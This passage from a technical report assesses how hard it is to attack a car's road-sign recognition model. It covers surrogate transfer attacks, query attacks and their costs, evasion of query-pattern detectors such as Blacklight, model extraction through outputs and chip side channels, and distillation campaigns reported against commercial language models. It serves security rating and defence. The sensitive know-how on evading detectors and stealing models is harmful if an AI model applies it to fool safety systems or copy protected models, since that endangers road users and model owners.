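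The higher figures are an upper limit, because an attacker doesn't know beforehand which surrogate will work. Under the stricter rule, most targets had 30 eligible surrogates, so two attacks produce 60 altered versions of each image. The attacker would have to try them on the target until one succeeded. Someone uploading a manipulated picture might get that many attempts, and someone with a donor unit could make them in private. If an attacker has only one attempt, the chance of success is much closer to the average.

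More attempts don't guarantee success either. No eligible version succeeded for about 35% of the images. If each of 60 versions had an independent 7% chance of success, all of them would fail for only about 1% of images, so the surrogates tended to fail on the same images.

On a mixed set of manipulations, the detectors ranked a manipulated image above an authentic one only about 75% of the time, on average. The success rates leave out images that a detector had already misjudged, but a more accurate detector might also resist transfer better, as the models of Alecci and colleagues did.

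### Which secrets lower transfer

Mamede and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of similarity helps an attacker. They compared pairs of detectors that shared one property with pairs that did not, keeping the other properties the same. The table shows how many percentage points sharing each property added to the success rate when the attacker used one surrogate.

| Property shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
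|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| General type of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Every difference was statistically significant, but which detail was most useful to hide depended on the attack. Hiding the backbone would hinder AutoAttack most, while hiding the pretraining or the training images would hinder CW-EOT more than hiding the backbone would. A rater who classifies these details separately cannot assign each a fixed value, because the attacker can choose the attack that depends least on whatever the maker has hidden.

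The table shows how much an attacker loses by using a different model from the target. An attacker who has to guess the target's model loses less on average, because the guess is sometimes right, as with randomly chosen defences. If six backbones were equally likely, an attacker using AutoAttack would lose 22.3 × 5/6, or about 18.6 points, on average. An attacker who can try one version of the attack for each backbone loses only the extra time. The same applies to pretraining if the maker started from one of a few popular public networks, but a privately pretrained network would be harder to match.

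The parameters are even harder to guess, but the study cannot isolate the effect of hiding them. No two of its 60 detectors had the same backbone, pretraining and training images, so every surrogate differed from its target in at least one of these as well as in its parameters. AutoAttack succeeded in 21% to 32% of cases on average when run on surrogates that shared the target's backbone, compared with almost 100% when the attacker had the target's parameters. Some of that gap is due to differences in pretraining or training images.

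Confidential training images may be the strongest remaining candidate for points, since an attacker cannot find them by working through a short list. But the 19.0 points in the table probably overstate their value for road signs. Detectors with different training images had learned to recognise different kinds of manipulation, such as swapped faces and entirely artificial ones, whereas a carmaker's photographs and a public collection show largely the same signs. The carmaker could measure how much its own photographs help an attacker by preparing the same attack on two surrogates, one trained on those photographs and the other on public ones, and comparing how often the resulting attacks mislead the car's model.

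## How far queries can replace design knowledge

An attacker whose surrogate poorly matches the hidden model can instead use a query attack, experimenting on the hidden model itself. The attacker needs a working copy of the model, or a connection to one, throughout the experiments.

Score-based attacks use the model's confidence scores. Decision-based attacks use only the final label, so they can also work on a product that reveals nothing else, such as a car that displays the speed limit it has read.

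### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees only scores has to estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and checking how the score changes. The obvious method is to change one colour value at a time. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values, so testing each one slightly higher and slightly lower takes 301,056 queries. The attacker needs a new gradient after every step.

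Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once, in random directions. Their estimate is

ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to n,

where P(x) is the probability that the model gives to the label of interest for image x, each uᵢ is a random direction, σ is a small distance and n is the number of directions. The difference in brackets is large if the probability changes quickly along uᵢ, so the directions that matter most get the most weight. The attacker tests a point on each side of x, which costs two queries per direction. They then move the image a short way along ĝ and repeat the process. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier ways of estimating the gradient.

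The estimate is still crude. If the number of directions tried, n, is much smaller than the number of colour values, d, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is about √(n/d). With 50 directions and 150,528 values, that is 0.018, so a small step achieves about 1.8% as much as a white-box attacker's. But over many steps the random errors partly cancel, while the correct part of each estimate adds up. If the gradient stayed the same for 100 steps, the attacker would have tried 5,000 directions, and the overall cosine would be √(5,000/150,528), or 0.18.

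Attackers can also reduce d by searching a restricted set of patterns instead of every possible image. Most attacks do this, as Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) note in *Rewriting the Budget*. If the attacker varies a coarse pattern with only 3,072 adjustable values, 50 directions give a cosine of 0.13 with the best coarse direction. This works well only if some coarse pattern can mislead the model.

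### Following the boundary between labels

An attacker learns less from labels, because most small changes to an input don't change the label. Decision-based attacks therefore work at the decision boundary, where a tiny change is enough to switch it.

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can start with any picture that has that label, such as a photograph of a speed-limit sign. The attacker takes a random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, then a small step towards the original. If the label is still wrong, they keep the new image. Otherwise, they return to the previous one. After many rounds, the image looks almost like the original but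 still has the wrong label.

On three networks that classify ImageNet photographs, the attack's final changes to the images were only 12% to 24% larger than those of the best white-box attack in the comparison. An attacker with enough queries therefore lost little by not having the parameters. But according to Salmani and colleagues, the original attack needed more than 100,000 queries to work reliably on large images, and later attacks have cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

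One of the main improvements was to learn from the failed attempts, which the Boundary Attack throws away. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate the direction of the gradient at a boundary point x from labels alone:

ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) · uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to B,

where B is the number of random directions, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the model gives the wrong label the attacker wants and −1 if it doesn't. Each direction costs one query. The attacker then moves the image along ĝ, choosing a step short enough to keep the wrong label. Finally, they search the line between the new image and the original for the boundary, halving the remaining stretch with each query. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

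A label might seem to contain much less information than a score, but near the boundary the difference is small. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, analysed a similar estimate from labels, using q random directions at right angles to one another. Its expected cosine with the true gradient is

√q · Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d + 1)/2)) ≈ √(2q/πd),

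where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For 50 directions and 150,528 values, the result is 0.0145, or 80% of what the same number of directions would give with exact scores. Most of the extra cost of a decision-based attack therefore comes from finding the boundary and returning to it after each step.

### From queries to hours

Suppose a score-based attacker takes 100 steps and estimates each gradient from 50 directions, with two queries per direction. The attack needs 10,000 queries. A remote service that accepts 30 queries a minute would take 5 hours and 33 minutes to answer them. A purchased device that processes 10 images a second would take less than 17 minutes.

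An attack can need considerably more queries when the model's outputs are coarser. Ilyas and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet classifier give a chosen wrong label while changing each colour value by at most 5% of its range. The table shows their results and how long the median attack would take at the same two speeds.

| What the model returned | Success rate | Median queries | At 30 a minute | At 10 a second |
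|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for every label | 99.2% | 11,550 | 6.4 hours | 19 minutes |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 28 hours | 83 minutes |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | 62.5 days | 3.1 days |

The label-only attack made up for the missing score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the chosen label remained, which is why it took so many queries. On the car standard's scale, its running time alone would score 17 points on the remote service but 1 point on the purchased device. The attack that used all the scores would finish within a day on either and score 0 for running time.

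### Recent attacks on labels

Decision-based attacks no longer need millions of queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which compare a new attack with older ones on an undefended ImageNet classifier. The table shows the share of images on which each attack succeeded within a given number of queries.

| Attack | Goal | Largest change to a colour value | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
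|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Any error | 3% of its range | 10.3% | 12.6% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| RayS | Any error | 3% | 47.9% | 67.6% | 88.4% | 93.4% |
| GuidedRay | Any error | 3% | 46.7% | 67.6% | 88.0% | 93.9% |
| HopSkipJump | A chosen error | 20% | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| RayS | A chosen error | 20% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GuidedRay | A chosen error | 20% | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |

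RayS and GuidedRay simplify the search by changing every colour value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to choose whether each one goes up or down. RayS reverses these choices in large blocks and then in smaller ones, keeping any reversal that brings the boundary closer. This works well when the attacker will accept any wrong label, but a pattern chosen without guidance almost never leads to one particular label out of a thousand. GuidedRay therefore starts with a picture that already has the desired label, makes varied copies of it and tests which ones point towards that label.

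GuidedRay's success rate for chosen errors after 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4% when it had 30 pictures of the desired class instead of one. Anyone can photograph 30 speed-limit signs, so these pictures would add nothing to the knowledge score. However, the test allowed large changes, up to a fifth of each colour's range.

Defensive training made a much bigger difference. On the small CIFAR-10 images, GuidedRay caused the error the attacker chose in 81.0% of cases on an undefended model but in only 5.7% on each of two defended ones, a gap that comes from training rather than secrecy.

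Attackers can also look for changes that seem natural instead of small. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, search in a compressed representation of the image, where each adjustment affects recognisable features instead of single pixels. They report that the changes needed to make ResNet-50 give a chosen wrong answer were six times smaller than in earlier attacks.

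The lowest query counts come from an attack that puts no limit on how much the image can change. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) had a language model suggest edits to the background, the weather and the object's surface. An image editor made the edits, and the attack used the target's scores to choose which ones to refine or combine. A separate check rejected images in which the main object was no longer intact. With at most 100 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of images across eight models, and successful attempts took 6 to 14 queries on average. The two models with defensive training were the easiest to mislead, perhaps because that training had prepared them for small pixel changes but not for fog or a new background.

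Few of these edits would help someone attack a car, since an attacker can't change the weather around a road sign. Repainting a surface is more realistic, but Song and colleagues edited pictures rather than physical objects. Their result still shows that a limit of 100 queries does not by itself make a model safe from an attacker who can see its scores.

Some of the edits also worked without further queries. When the researchers applied the same instructions to new pictures of the same kind of object, eleven models misclassified 42% to 44% of them on average. These figures may include some pictures that the models would have misclassified without the edits. But if a set of instructions can mislead a model on new pictures, one attacker can make the queries needed to find it and many others can use it.

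### Starting from a surrogate

The formula for the accuracy of an estimated gradient can also be used to calculate how many queries a surrogate can save. In the earlier example, the surrogate's gradient had a cosine of 0.25 with the target's and required no queries. To get an equally good estimate from scores, an attacker would need 150,528 × 0.25² = 9,408 random directions, or 18,816 queries.

The simplest way to combine the methods is to try transferred images first and use queries only where those images fail. Suya and colleagues did this and cut the number of queries an older attack needed by about 95%. Other attacks use surrogates throughout, including two that *RobustBlack* (2024) describes. BASES uses several surrogates and adjusts the weight of each according to the target's outputs. TREMBA trains a program on surrogates to generate altered images, then uses queries to find the settings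 that work best on the target.

Ma and colleagues apply the idea when the attacker sees only labels. At each step they calculate the direction that the surrogate recommends and add a set of random directions. They then measure how much closer the boundary gets along the surrogate's direction and weight it accordingly. If α is the cosine between the surrogate's direction and the true gradient, the combined estimate has an expected squared cosine of about

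α² + (1 − α²) · 2q/πd.

With α = 0.25 and 50 directions, nearly all of the accuracy comes from the surrogate, and the cosine is 17 times as large as without the surrogate. With a poor surrogate, at α = 0.01, the random directions contribute more than the surrogate does, and the cosine is 0.018. This is still slightly better than the 0.0145 from random directions alone, so an attacker risks little by trying a surrogate that may be unsuitable.

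The researchers tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the average distance between the altered image and the original after a given number of queries. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the distance was below about 12.3, which corresponds to a typical change of 8 steps out of 255 in each colour value.

| Target | Surrogates | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
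|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | None | 37.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-101 | One | 18.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-101 | Five | 15.6 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Swin Transformer | None | 86.4 | 53.4 | 20.7 | 9.9 |
| Swin Transformer | One | 69.4 | 39.4 | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Swin Transformer | Five | 37.7 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

On the Swin Transformer, an attacker with five surrogates got as close in 2,000 queries as an attacker without any got in 8,000. A single surrogate was much less useful there than on ResNet-101, and after 10,000 queries it made almost no difference. Surrogates also helped less when the attacker wanted a particular label. In one such test, on the ViT model, the average distance after 10,000 queries was 13.9 without surrogates and 12.2 with two.

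A combined attack may require design knowledge that a pure query attack does not. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) that published transfer attacks often rely on the target's training data or number of classes without acknowledging it, and that this inflates their success rates. A rater who uses a combined attack's low query count should therefore check how the researchers built the surrogate.

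### What a remote service can do

The owner of a remote service can limit how fast attackers send queries and charge for each one. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues noted that one commercial service charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack in their experiments would have cost about $22 with all the scores, $113 with only the top score and $6,474 with only labels. Limits on speed vary widely. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote about it in 2019, so 10,000 queries would have taken under six minutes.

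An owner can also withhold the scores or make them less precise. Khine and colleagues write that commercial services typically return only labels, while Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, write that image services frequently disclose scores for the most likely labels. It isn't clear how often owners restrict scores, so a rater has to check the particular interface. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, consider rounding the scores or adding noise an easy defence against score-based attacks, but an attacker can then use only the labels.

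Some queries do the attacker more harm than others. Salmani and colleagues describe an attacker trying to get a forbidden picture past the filter of a social network that allows 2,400 posts a day but suspends an account after about 5 to 10 violations. In ordinary decision-based attacks, the filter flags about half of the attacker's test pictures. If the limit is 10 violations, the attacker loses an account about every 20 queries, so an attack with 10,000 queries would use up about 500 accounts.

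An attacker can avoid violations by testing mostly pictures that are likely to pass, but that takes many more queries. One earlier attack of this kind made about a million harmless queries for every 100 violations. The violations would cost 10 accounts, but staying within the daily limit would take more than 400. Salmani and colleagues therefore minimise the total cost

N₁ · c + N₂,

where N₁ is the number of queries that raise an alarm, N₂ is the number that don't, and c is the cost of an alarm compared with an ordinary query. To find the boundary, their attacker tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the safe end of the line instead of halfway. If an alarm costs nine times as much as an ordinary query, that is a tenth of the way. They also take most of the samples for the gradient from the safe side of the boundary and give more weight to the few that raise an alarm. In some settings these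 changes improved the results by up to 40%.

Because some replies have worse consequences for the attacker than others, the number of queries is a poor measure of how hard a remote service is to attack. A rater also needs to know which replies have these consequences and how easily the attacker can get a new account.

### Detecting a suspicious series of queries

A single query in an attack may look harmless, but the series usually contains thousands of nearly identical images. Several defences look for this pattern. An early one compared each query with previous queries from the same account, so an attacker could evade it by using several accounts. Blacklight, a better-known detector, compares queries from all accounts. It divides each image into short stretches, converts each stretch into a code, and raises an alarm if too many codes match those of an earlier image. The owner can then block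 the accounts or investigate.

Later work found ways to evade Blacklight. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that it still detected existing decision-based attacks in 95% to 100% of cases, but that a modified attack avoided detection. Lee and colleagues also evaded it. A maker that relies on such a detector should therefore test it against attackers who know how it works, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for any defence.

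False alarms are another difficulty, because the frames of a surveillance video resemble one another as closely as the queries in an attack do. Lee and colleagues try to tell the two apart by how the model's scores change over time. In an attack, each query depends on earlier replies, so the scores follow a pattern, while the scores for ordinary frames should vary independently. Their detector found all the attacks in their tests and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless series. They report corresponding figures of 97% and 42% for earlier detectors.

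Even a 6% false-alarm rate may be too high for a busy service. If one series in 10,000 is an attack, the owner would get about 600 false alarms for each real attack. Blocking every flagged customer would be impractical, but slowing them down or asking for identification might be workable.

Detection would be harder still inside a car. The camera captures nearly identical images whenever the car waits at a junction, so a detector that looks for similar images would keep raising false alarms. At most, the detector could switch off a function or notify the maker, since it could not ban the owner. An attacker who studies the unit in private can prevent the notification by disconnecting the unit from the network.

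### Experiments on a purchased car

An attacker with a donor unit doesn't have to pay per query, use accounts or risk setting off alarms, but may still lack a convenient way to submit images. Feeding images straight into the electronics is fast but may require specialised equipment, which scores 4 points. Showing them to the camera on a screen needs only standard equipment, but reflections, focus and small movements can change the result between trials.

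Attackers can reduce this noise by repeating each trial. If the car's reaction is correct for a given picture 80% of the time, the majority of five independent trials is correct 94% of the time. An attack that needs 10,000 reliable answers would then take 50,000 trials, or about 14 hours at one picture a second on a screen.

Testing printed signs is much slower. If printing, mounting and testing each version took five minutes, 10,000 trials would take almost 35 days of uninterrupted work, and 50,000 would take 174 days. Either would score 17 points for elapsed time. A sensible attacker would do nearly all the work on a screen or a surrogate and print only the most promising patterns, so a rater who assumed that every query needed a printed sign would greatly overstate the effort.

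Patterns that work on a screen may still fail outdoors. Panebianco and colleagues tested how well altered pictures withstand ordinary image compression, using four score-based attacks on 150 pictures each to make a model mistake cats for dogs. Their own attack used a surrogate to find the parts of the picture that matter most and concentrated its queries there. After compression, fewer than 19% of its pictures stayed within 0.05 of their earlier confidence score, and the other attacks did worse. But most pictures from their own attack lost less than 0.3, so an attacker could compensate by continuing until the model is more confident in the wrong answer. An attacker who queries the complete car can also test patterns after the car's own image processing.

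### Which factors should reflect the cost

A query attack replaces design knowledge with access and time, so its difficulty belongs under window of opportunity, elapsed time and equipment. The rater should avoid counting one obstacle under two factors. A limit of 30 queries a minute belongs under elapsed time because it makes the attack take longer. The rater can then use window of opportunity to reflect the chance that the service refuses to answer. A service that accepts anyone with a payment card might justify 1 point for easy access. One that verifies its customers and blocks them after a few alarms might justify 10 points for difficult access, if the owner has tested the blocking against a capable attacker.

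Sometimes a query attack does need a secret. Suppose a camera unit shows only labels, but a confidential document explains how to read the scores as well. The document is worth 7 points under the knowledge factor, but the attacker can do without it by using a decision-based attack. By the earlier formula, secrecy adds at most the extra points that this substitute adds to the rating. At the query counts Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2018, working from labels adds 1 point for time on a device that processes 10 images a second, so keeping the document secret adds 1 point instead of 7. On a service limited to 30 queries a minute, working from labels adds 17 points for time, which is more than 7, so keeping the document secret adds the full 7.

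Newer attacks reduce even that. If 5,000 queries are enough, a decision-based attack takes less than three hours on the slow service, and hiding the model's output scores adds nothing to the time rating. Secrecy may still earn points if the attacker needs a particular error, since GuidedRay's success rate in that test was only 40% with one reference picture, even with large changes. The rater would have to base those points on tests of that kind of error.

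If a maker runs the same model in its cars and on a remote service, the service's limits do not protect the cars. An attacker can prepare on a donor unit, where the maker cannot block queries, and the highest-path rule gives the threat scenario the rating of that easier route. If a software update makes a finished pattern fail, the attacker can install the update on the donor unit and rerun the attack. At 10 images a second, 10,000 queries take another 17 minutes.

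## Whether a deployed model can be kept secret

The donor unit that answers an attacker's queries also contains the model's parameters. A rater can therefore treat the parameters as confidential only if buyers cannot read them out of the unit.

An attacker who has an exact copy of the model, with the same parameters, can carry out a white-box attack. An approximate copy that usually gives the same answers can serve as a surrogate, and a good one may work almost as well. Attackers may therefore already have all they need even if nobody has recovered the exact parameters.

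### Copying a model through its outputs

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated copying on the online prediction services of BigML and Amazon. One of its methods works on logistic models, which multiply each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, add the results and a constant b, and convert the sum into a probability p. Reversing the conversion gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

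Each query yields one linear equation with d + 1 unknowns, where d is the number of inputs. For a model with 20 inputs, 21 suitable queries reveal every parameter exactly. The most obvious defence is to withhold the probabilities. This makes the attack less effective, but an attacker who sees only labels can still train an imitation of the model.

The many layers of a deep network make it much harder to copy exactly. The first method that used only labels, published in 2024, had a step that required exponentially growing computation, and a 2025 method removed that requirement. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) then carried out the whole procedure on trained networks without looking inside them. The networks classified small pictures of digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The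 copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, although these inputs were random numbers, not pictures.

The method assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the model calculates with high precision. A car's camera model meets none of these conditions by default. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) sped up one slow step by several orders of magnitude, but its targets were also small, including LeNet-5, an early digit-recognition network. Exact copying from labels is therefore not yet a realistic threat to a modern camera model. A rater should not assume this will hold for the life of the car, given how much the methods have improved since 2024.

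Researchers have already extracted parts of far larger models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000 in queries. The final layer also revealed the width of the models' internal representation, which OpenAI had not disclosed, but they did not recover the other layers.

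Most attempts to copy a model try to reproduce its abilities rather than recover its parameters. In distillation, someone trains one model on the outputs of another. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) used distillation to imitate commercial embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The outputs needed for training cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere.

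AI companies report distillation on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The accounts in the first case averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so an owner who looked only for heavy use by single accounts might have missed them. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies share information about such campaigns and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers.

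These are accusations by an affected company and its government, and the figures count exchanges, not how much ability the copiers gained. The accusations concern models that run only on the owner's servers, where the owner can at least close accounts. Someone who has bought a car faces no such limit. A camera unit that processes 10 images a second could label 16 million road pictures in 18.5 days, and the attacker could then train a surrogate on them. The labelling scores 4 points for elapsed time and none for knowledge.

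### Encrypted models on phones

A maker can encrypt the model file, but the device has to decrypt it before running the model. Researchers have tested this weakness mostly on phone apps. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018) reports extracting 176 models from 71 apps, of which the researchers could analyse 98. Some of the rest were encrypted or in unfamiliar formats. Other apps yielded no model, possibly because they hid it well or downloaded it only when needed.

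For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), researchers ran 29 apps that protected their models and extracted models from 18. Most of the decrypted models were unprotected in the phone's memory. The same models, with the same protection, appeared in 347 apps, so one extraction exposed many products. Carmakers that buy the same camera unit would face a similar risk.

Encryption stops some attempts. In a pilot study for *THEMIS* (2025), an earlier method of reading models from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. But that method was meant to work on many apps without adjustment, and someone who studies a single product can adapt the method to it. A carmaker that wants credit for encryption would need tests on its own unit.

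### Reading the software of a vehicle computer

Car components usually have stronger read-out protection than phone apps, yet researchers have defeated it repeatedly. Several of the ten vehicle attacks that Breier and Hou examined gave the attackers a component's firmware, the stored software that may include a machine-learning model, though none of the ten was aimed at a model. One team copied the complete firmware of an instrument cluster in about three days, using some 300,000 voltage glitches. Another extracted firmware and secrets from two manufacturers' gateway units without modifying the hardware. In 2025, a third team took control of all three subsystems of an electric car's central computer.

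According to Breier and Hou, voltage-glitching equipment costs tens of dollars and electromagnetic-pulse equipment costs a few hundred. They also list proprietary models among the assets that a hardware risk assessment should consider.

If buyers can read out the parameters this way, the rater should add the read-out to the attack path as a step, score its time, expertise and equipment, and give 0 points for knowledge. Breier and Hou's voltage glitch scores 14 points for the first attacker. Adding 11 more because the maker calls the file strictly confidential would count the same obstacle twice, since the glitch is how the attacker gets the secret file. The 14 points may not apply to later attackers, because the first one can publish the file.

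Secure hardware protects a model less well than it protects a cryptographic key. A security module can store a key and do all the calculations that need it, so the key never has to leave. The module can also hold the key that decrypts the model, but the decrypted parameters must still reach the processor that runs the model. Giving each car a different decryption key would not limit the damage from a leak, because every car's file decrypts to the same parameters.

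### Measuring a chip while it runs the model

When the software is well protected, an attacker can try a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from physical effects such as a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. These effects vary slightly with the numbers the chip is processing. The attacker records them over many runs (each recording is called a trace) and looks for the parameter value that best explains the variation.

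In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one weight from a network on a small Arm processor. They needed 263 traces, after first collecting 50,000 others from the same board with weights they knew. The network had only 67 weights, and the one they recovered was the easiest to attack because the chip multiplied it directly by an input the attacker chose.

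Larger processors run many calculations at once, which blurs the signal. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) explains that the attacker must either account for all the weights being processed together or place a probe close enough to measure one unit. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues still recovered weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and robots. Recording traces took ten days on one board and one day on a newer one. Aligning the traces took another day or two, and calculating each weight then took five or six minutes.

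At five minutes per weight, recovering the 11 million weights of ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, would take about 105 years on one machine or 38 days on 1,000, assuming the method works on every layer. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) note in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that earlier studies had recovered at most the first two layers of larger networks. They tested what happens when an attacker tries to go beyond those layers.

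They simulated the traces so they could start with noise-free measurements. The table shows how many traces they needed to make a copy as accurate as the original.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 200,000 were not enough |

Depth mattered far more than the number of weights. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are similar in size, but the failed attempt on ResNet-18 used more than $5,000 of computing time. For comparison, the same kind of attack recovers a key for the standard AES cipher from fewer than ten noise-free traces.

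Rounding causes part of the difficulty. A network adds many small products to a running total that has limited precision. In the 16-bit format that Qaiss and colleagues studied, the next number after 8 is about 8.008, so adding 0.003 to 8 gives 8 again. Several candidate weights can therefore produce the same total, and the attacker cannot tell them apart. The inputs to deeper layers also vary less from picture to picture, which gives the attacker less to compare.

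The researchers recovered far fewer weights with realistic noise, which they estimated from the BarraCUDA results. Using 12.24 million traces, they exactly recovered 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of a trained network and 1.74% in the second. When they repeated the more favourable conditions of the earlier work, with random weights and the correct preceding values supplied, they recovered 85.8% and 76.4%. These results are the strongest published evidence that an owner can keep the parameters of a running model secret from someone who can only measure the chip.

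It has two weaknesses as a basis for points. Qaiss and colleagues did not test models that use whole numbers, which may be easier to recover. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked a model with 8-bit whole-number weights on the specialised circuits that modern graphics processors use for machine learning. The attack needed fewer measurements than before because it combined the signals of many calculations that share a weight, although the network had only two layers.

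An attacker also doesn't need to recover every weight exactly, because the rounding that hides the correct values also hides small errors in the copy. An exact copy of the small classifier could require more than 150,000 noise-free traces, but attacks prepared on an approximate copy from 5,000 traces succeeded as often as white-box attacks. Attacks also transferred better from a partial copy, in which the researchers kept the layers they had recovered and trained the rest themselves, than from a surrogate trained from scratch. These results show how little an attacker needs to recover, but because all the copies came from noise-free traces, they don't show that someone could recover it from a real car.

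Some attackers disturb the chip instead of only measuring it. Hettinga's *Laying the groundwork for robust AI certifications* describes how researchers at the French research institute CEA-Leti used laser pulses to change stored bits on small processors. They obtained information about the model's parameters by comparing its answers with and without the changes. The article gives no cost or number of parameters, so it shows that the attack is possible but provides no basis for a score.

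A model's architecture is easier to recover than its parameters. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), different layer types produce distinct patterns in a chip's power and electromagnetic signals, and on simpler models an observer can count the layers. Parallel hardware makes this harder.

### Parts that were never secret

A carmaker may classify its whole model as confidential although much of it came from public sources. If the carmaker started from a public pretrained network, attackers who work out which one it was can download it, and small clues can be enough to identify it. Cohere published its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for its model, and the tokenizer's type suggested that the model was based on BERT, a public network. *Can't Hide Behind the API* suggests this is why Cohere's model was easier to imitate than OpenAI's.

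A model built on a public network also has fewer parameters to steal. Developers often adapt a network with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the correction can be the product of two thin tables, 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000, which together contain 8,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the original million. *Kraken* notes that a thief who has the public network needs only those numbers. A rater should classify the public weights as public and consider a higher level only for the changes.

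The same division applies to other information. A patent must explain the invention, so a maker cannot claim that the method it describes is confidential, although the patent may not show which products use that method. A supplier's conference paper may disclose an architecture or a training method. If the maker builds on open driving software, the published code may show how the system prepares camera images, and the project may also publish trained models. Standard collections of road-sign photographs are public even if the maker adds its own. The rater can search these sources before accepting the maker's label for each item.

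### Secrecy over a vehicle's life

A model that is secret when a car goes on sale must stay secret for well over a decade. During that time, as Breier and Hou point out, people resell and repair vehicles and dismantle them for parts. Many carmakers do not control the chips in their suppliers' products, and the suppliers rely on the chip maker's security. The model may therefore pass through several organisations, each with its own staff and servers.

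Small risks add up over such a period. Suppose four organisations hold the parameters and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking them, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in 12 years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38%. The 1% is an assumption, but a rater who gives points for the whole life of the car is also assuming something about the chance of a leak. The calculation leaves out extraction from the cars, which becomes more likely once someone publishes an attack on the chip they use.

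Nobody can recall a leaked model, so the maker has to replace it. A software update helps only if the new model differs enough from the old one. Developers often continue training from the existing parameters, which keeps the architecture, the pretraining and most of the training images the same. Mamede and colleagues found that each of these similarities makes attacks transfer better, so the leaked version may remain a good surrogate for the updated one. Cars that miss the update still run the leaked model.

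A maker can avoid many of these problems by running the model only on its own servers. Attackers can still use its answers to copy its abilities, but they have no chip to measure or file to read. Qaiss and colleagues say companies move models onto devices to reduce delay, keep them available and avoid sending sensitive data to a server. A car that must recognise a stop sign needs a fast model that is always available, so its camera model has to be on board. Server-only models suit functions that can wait, such as checking maps.

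### Levels a rater could defend

The table gives the highest level the evidence could support for each kind of knowledge. If the maker cannot meet the condition, the rater should use a lower level. For anything buyers can read from the car, that lower level is public. An attack that does not need the item still scores 0 for it.

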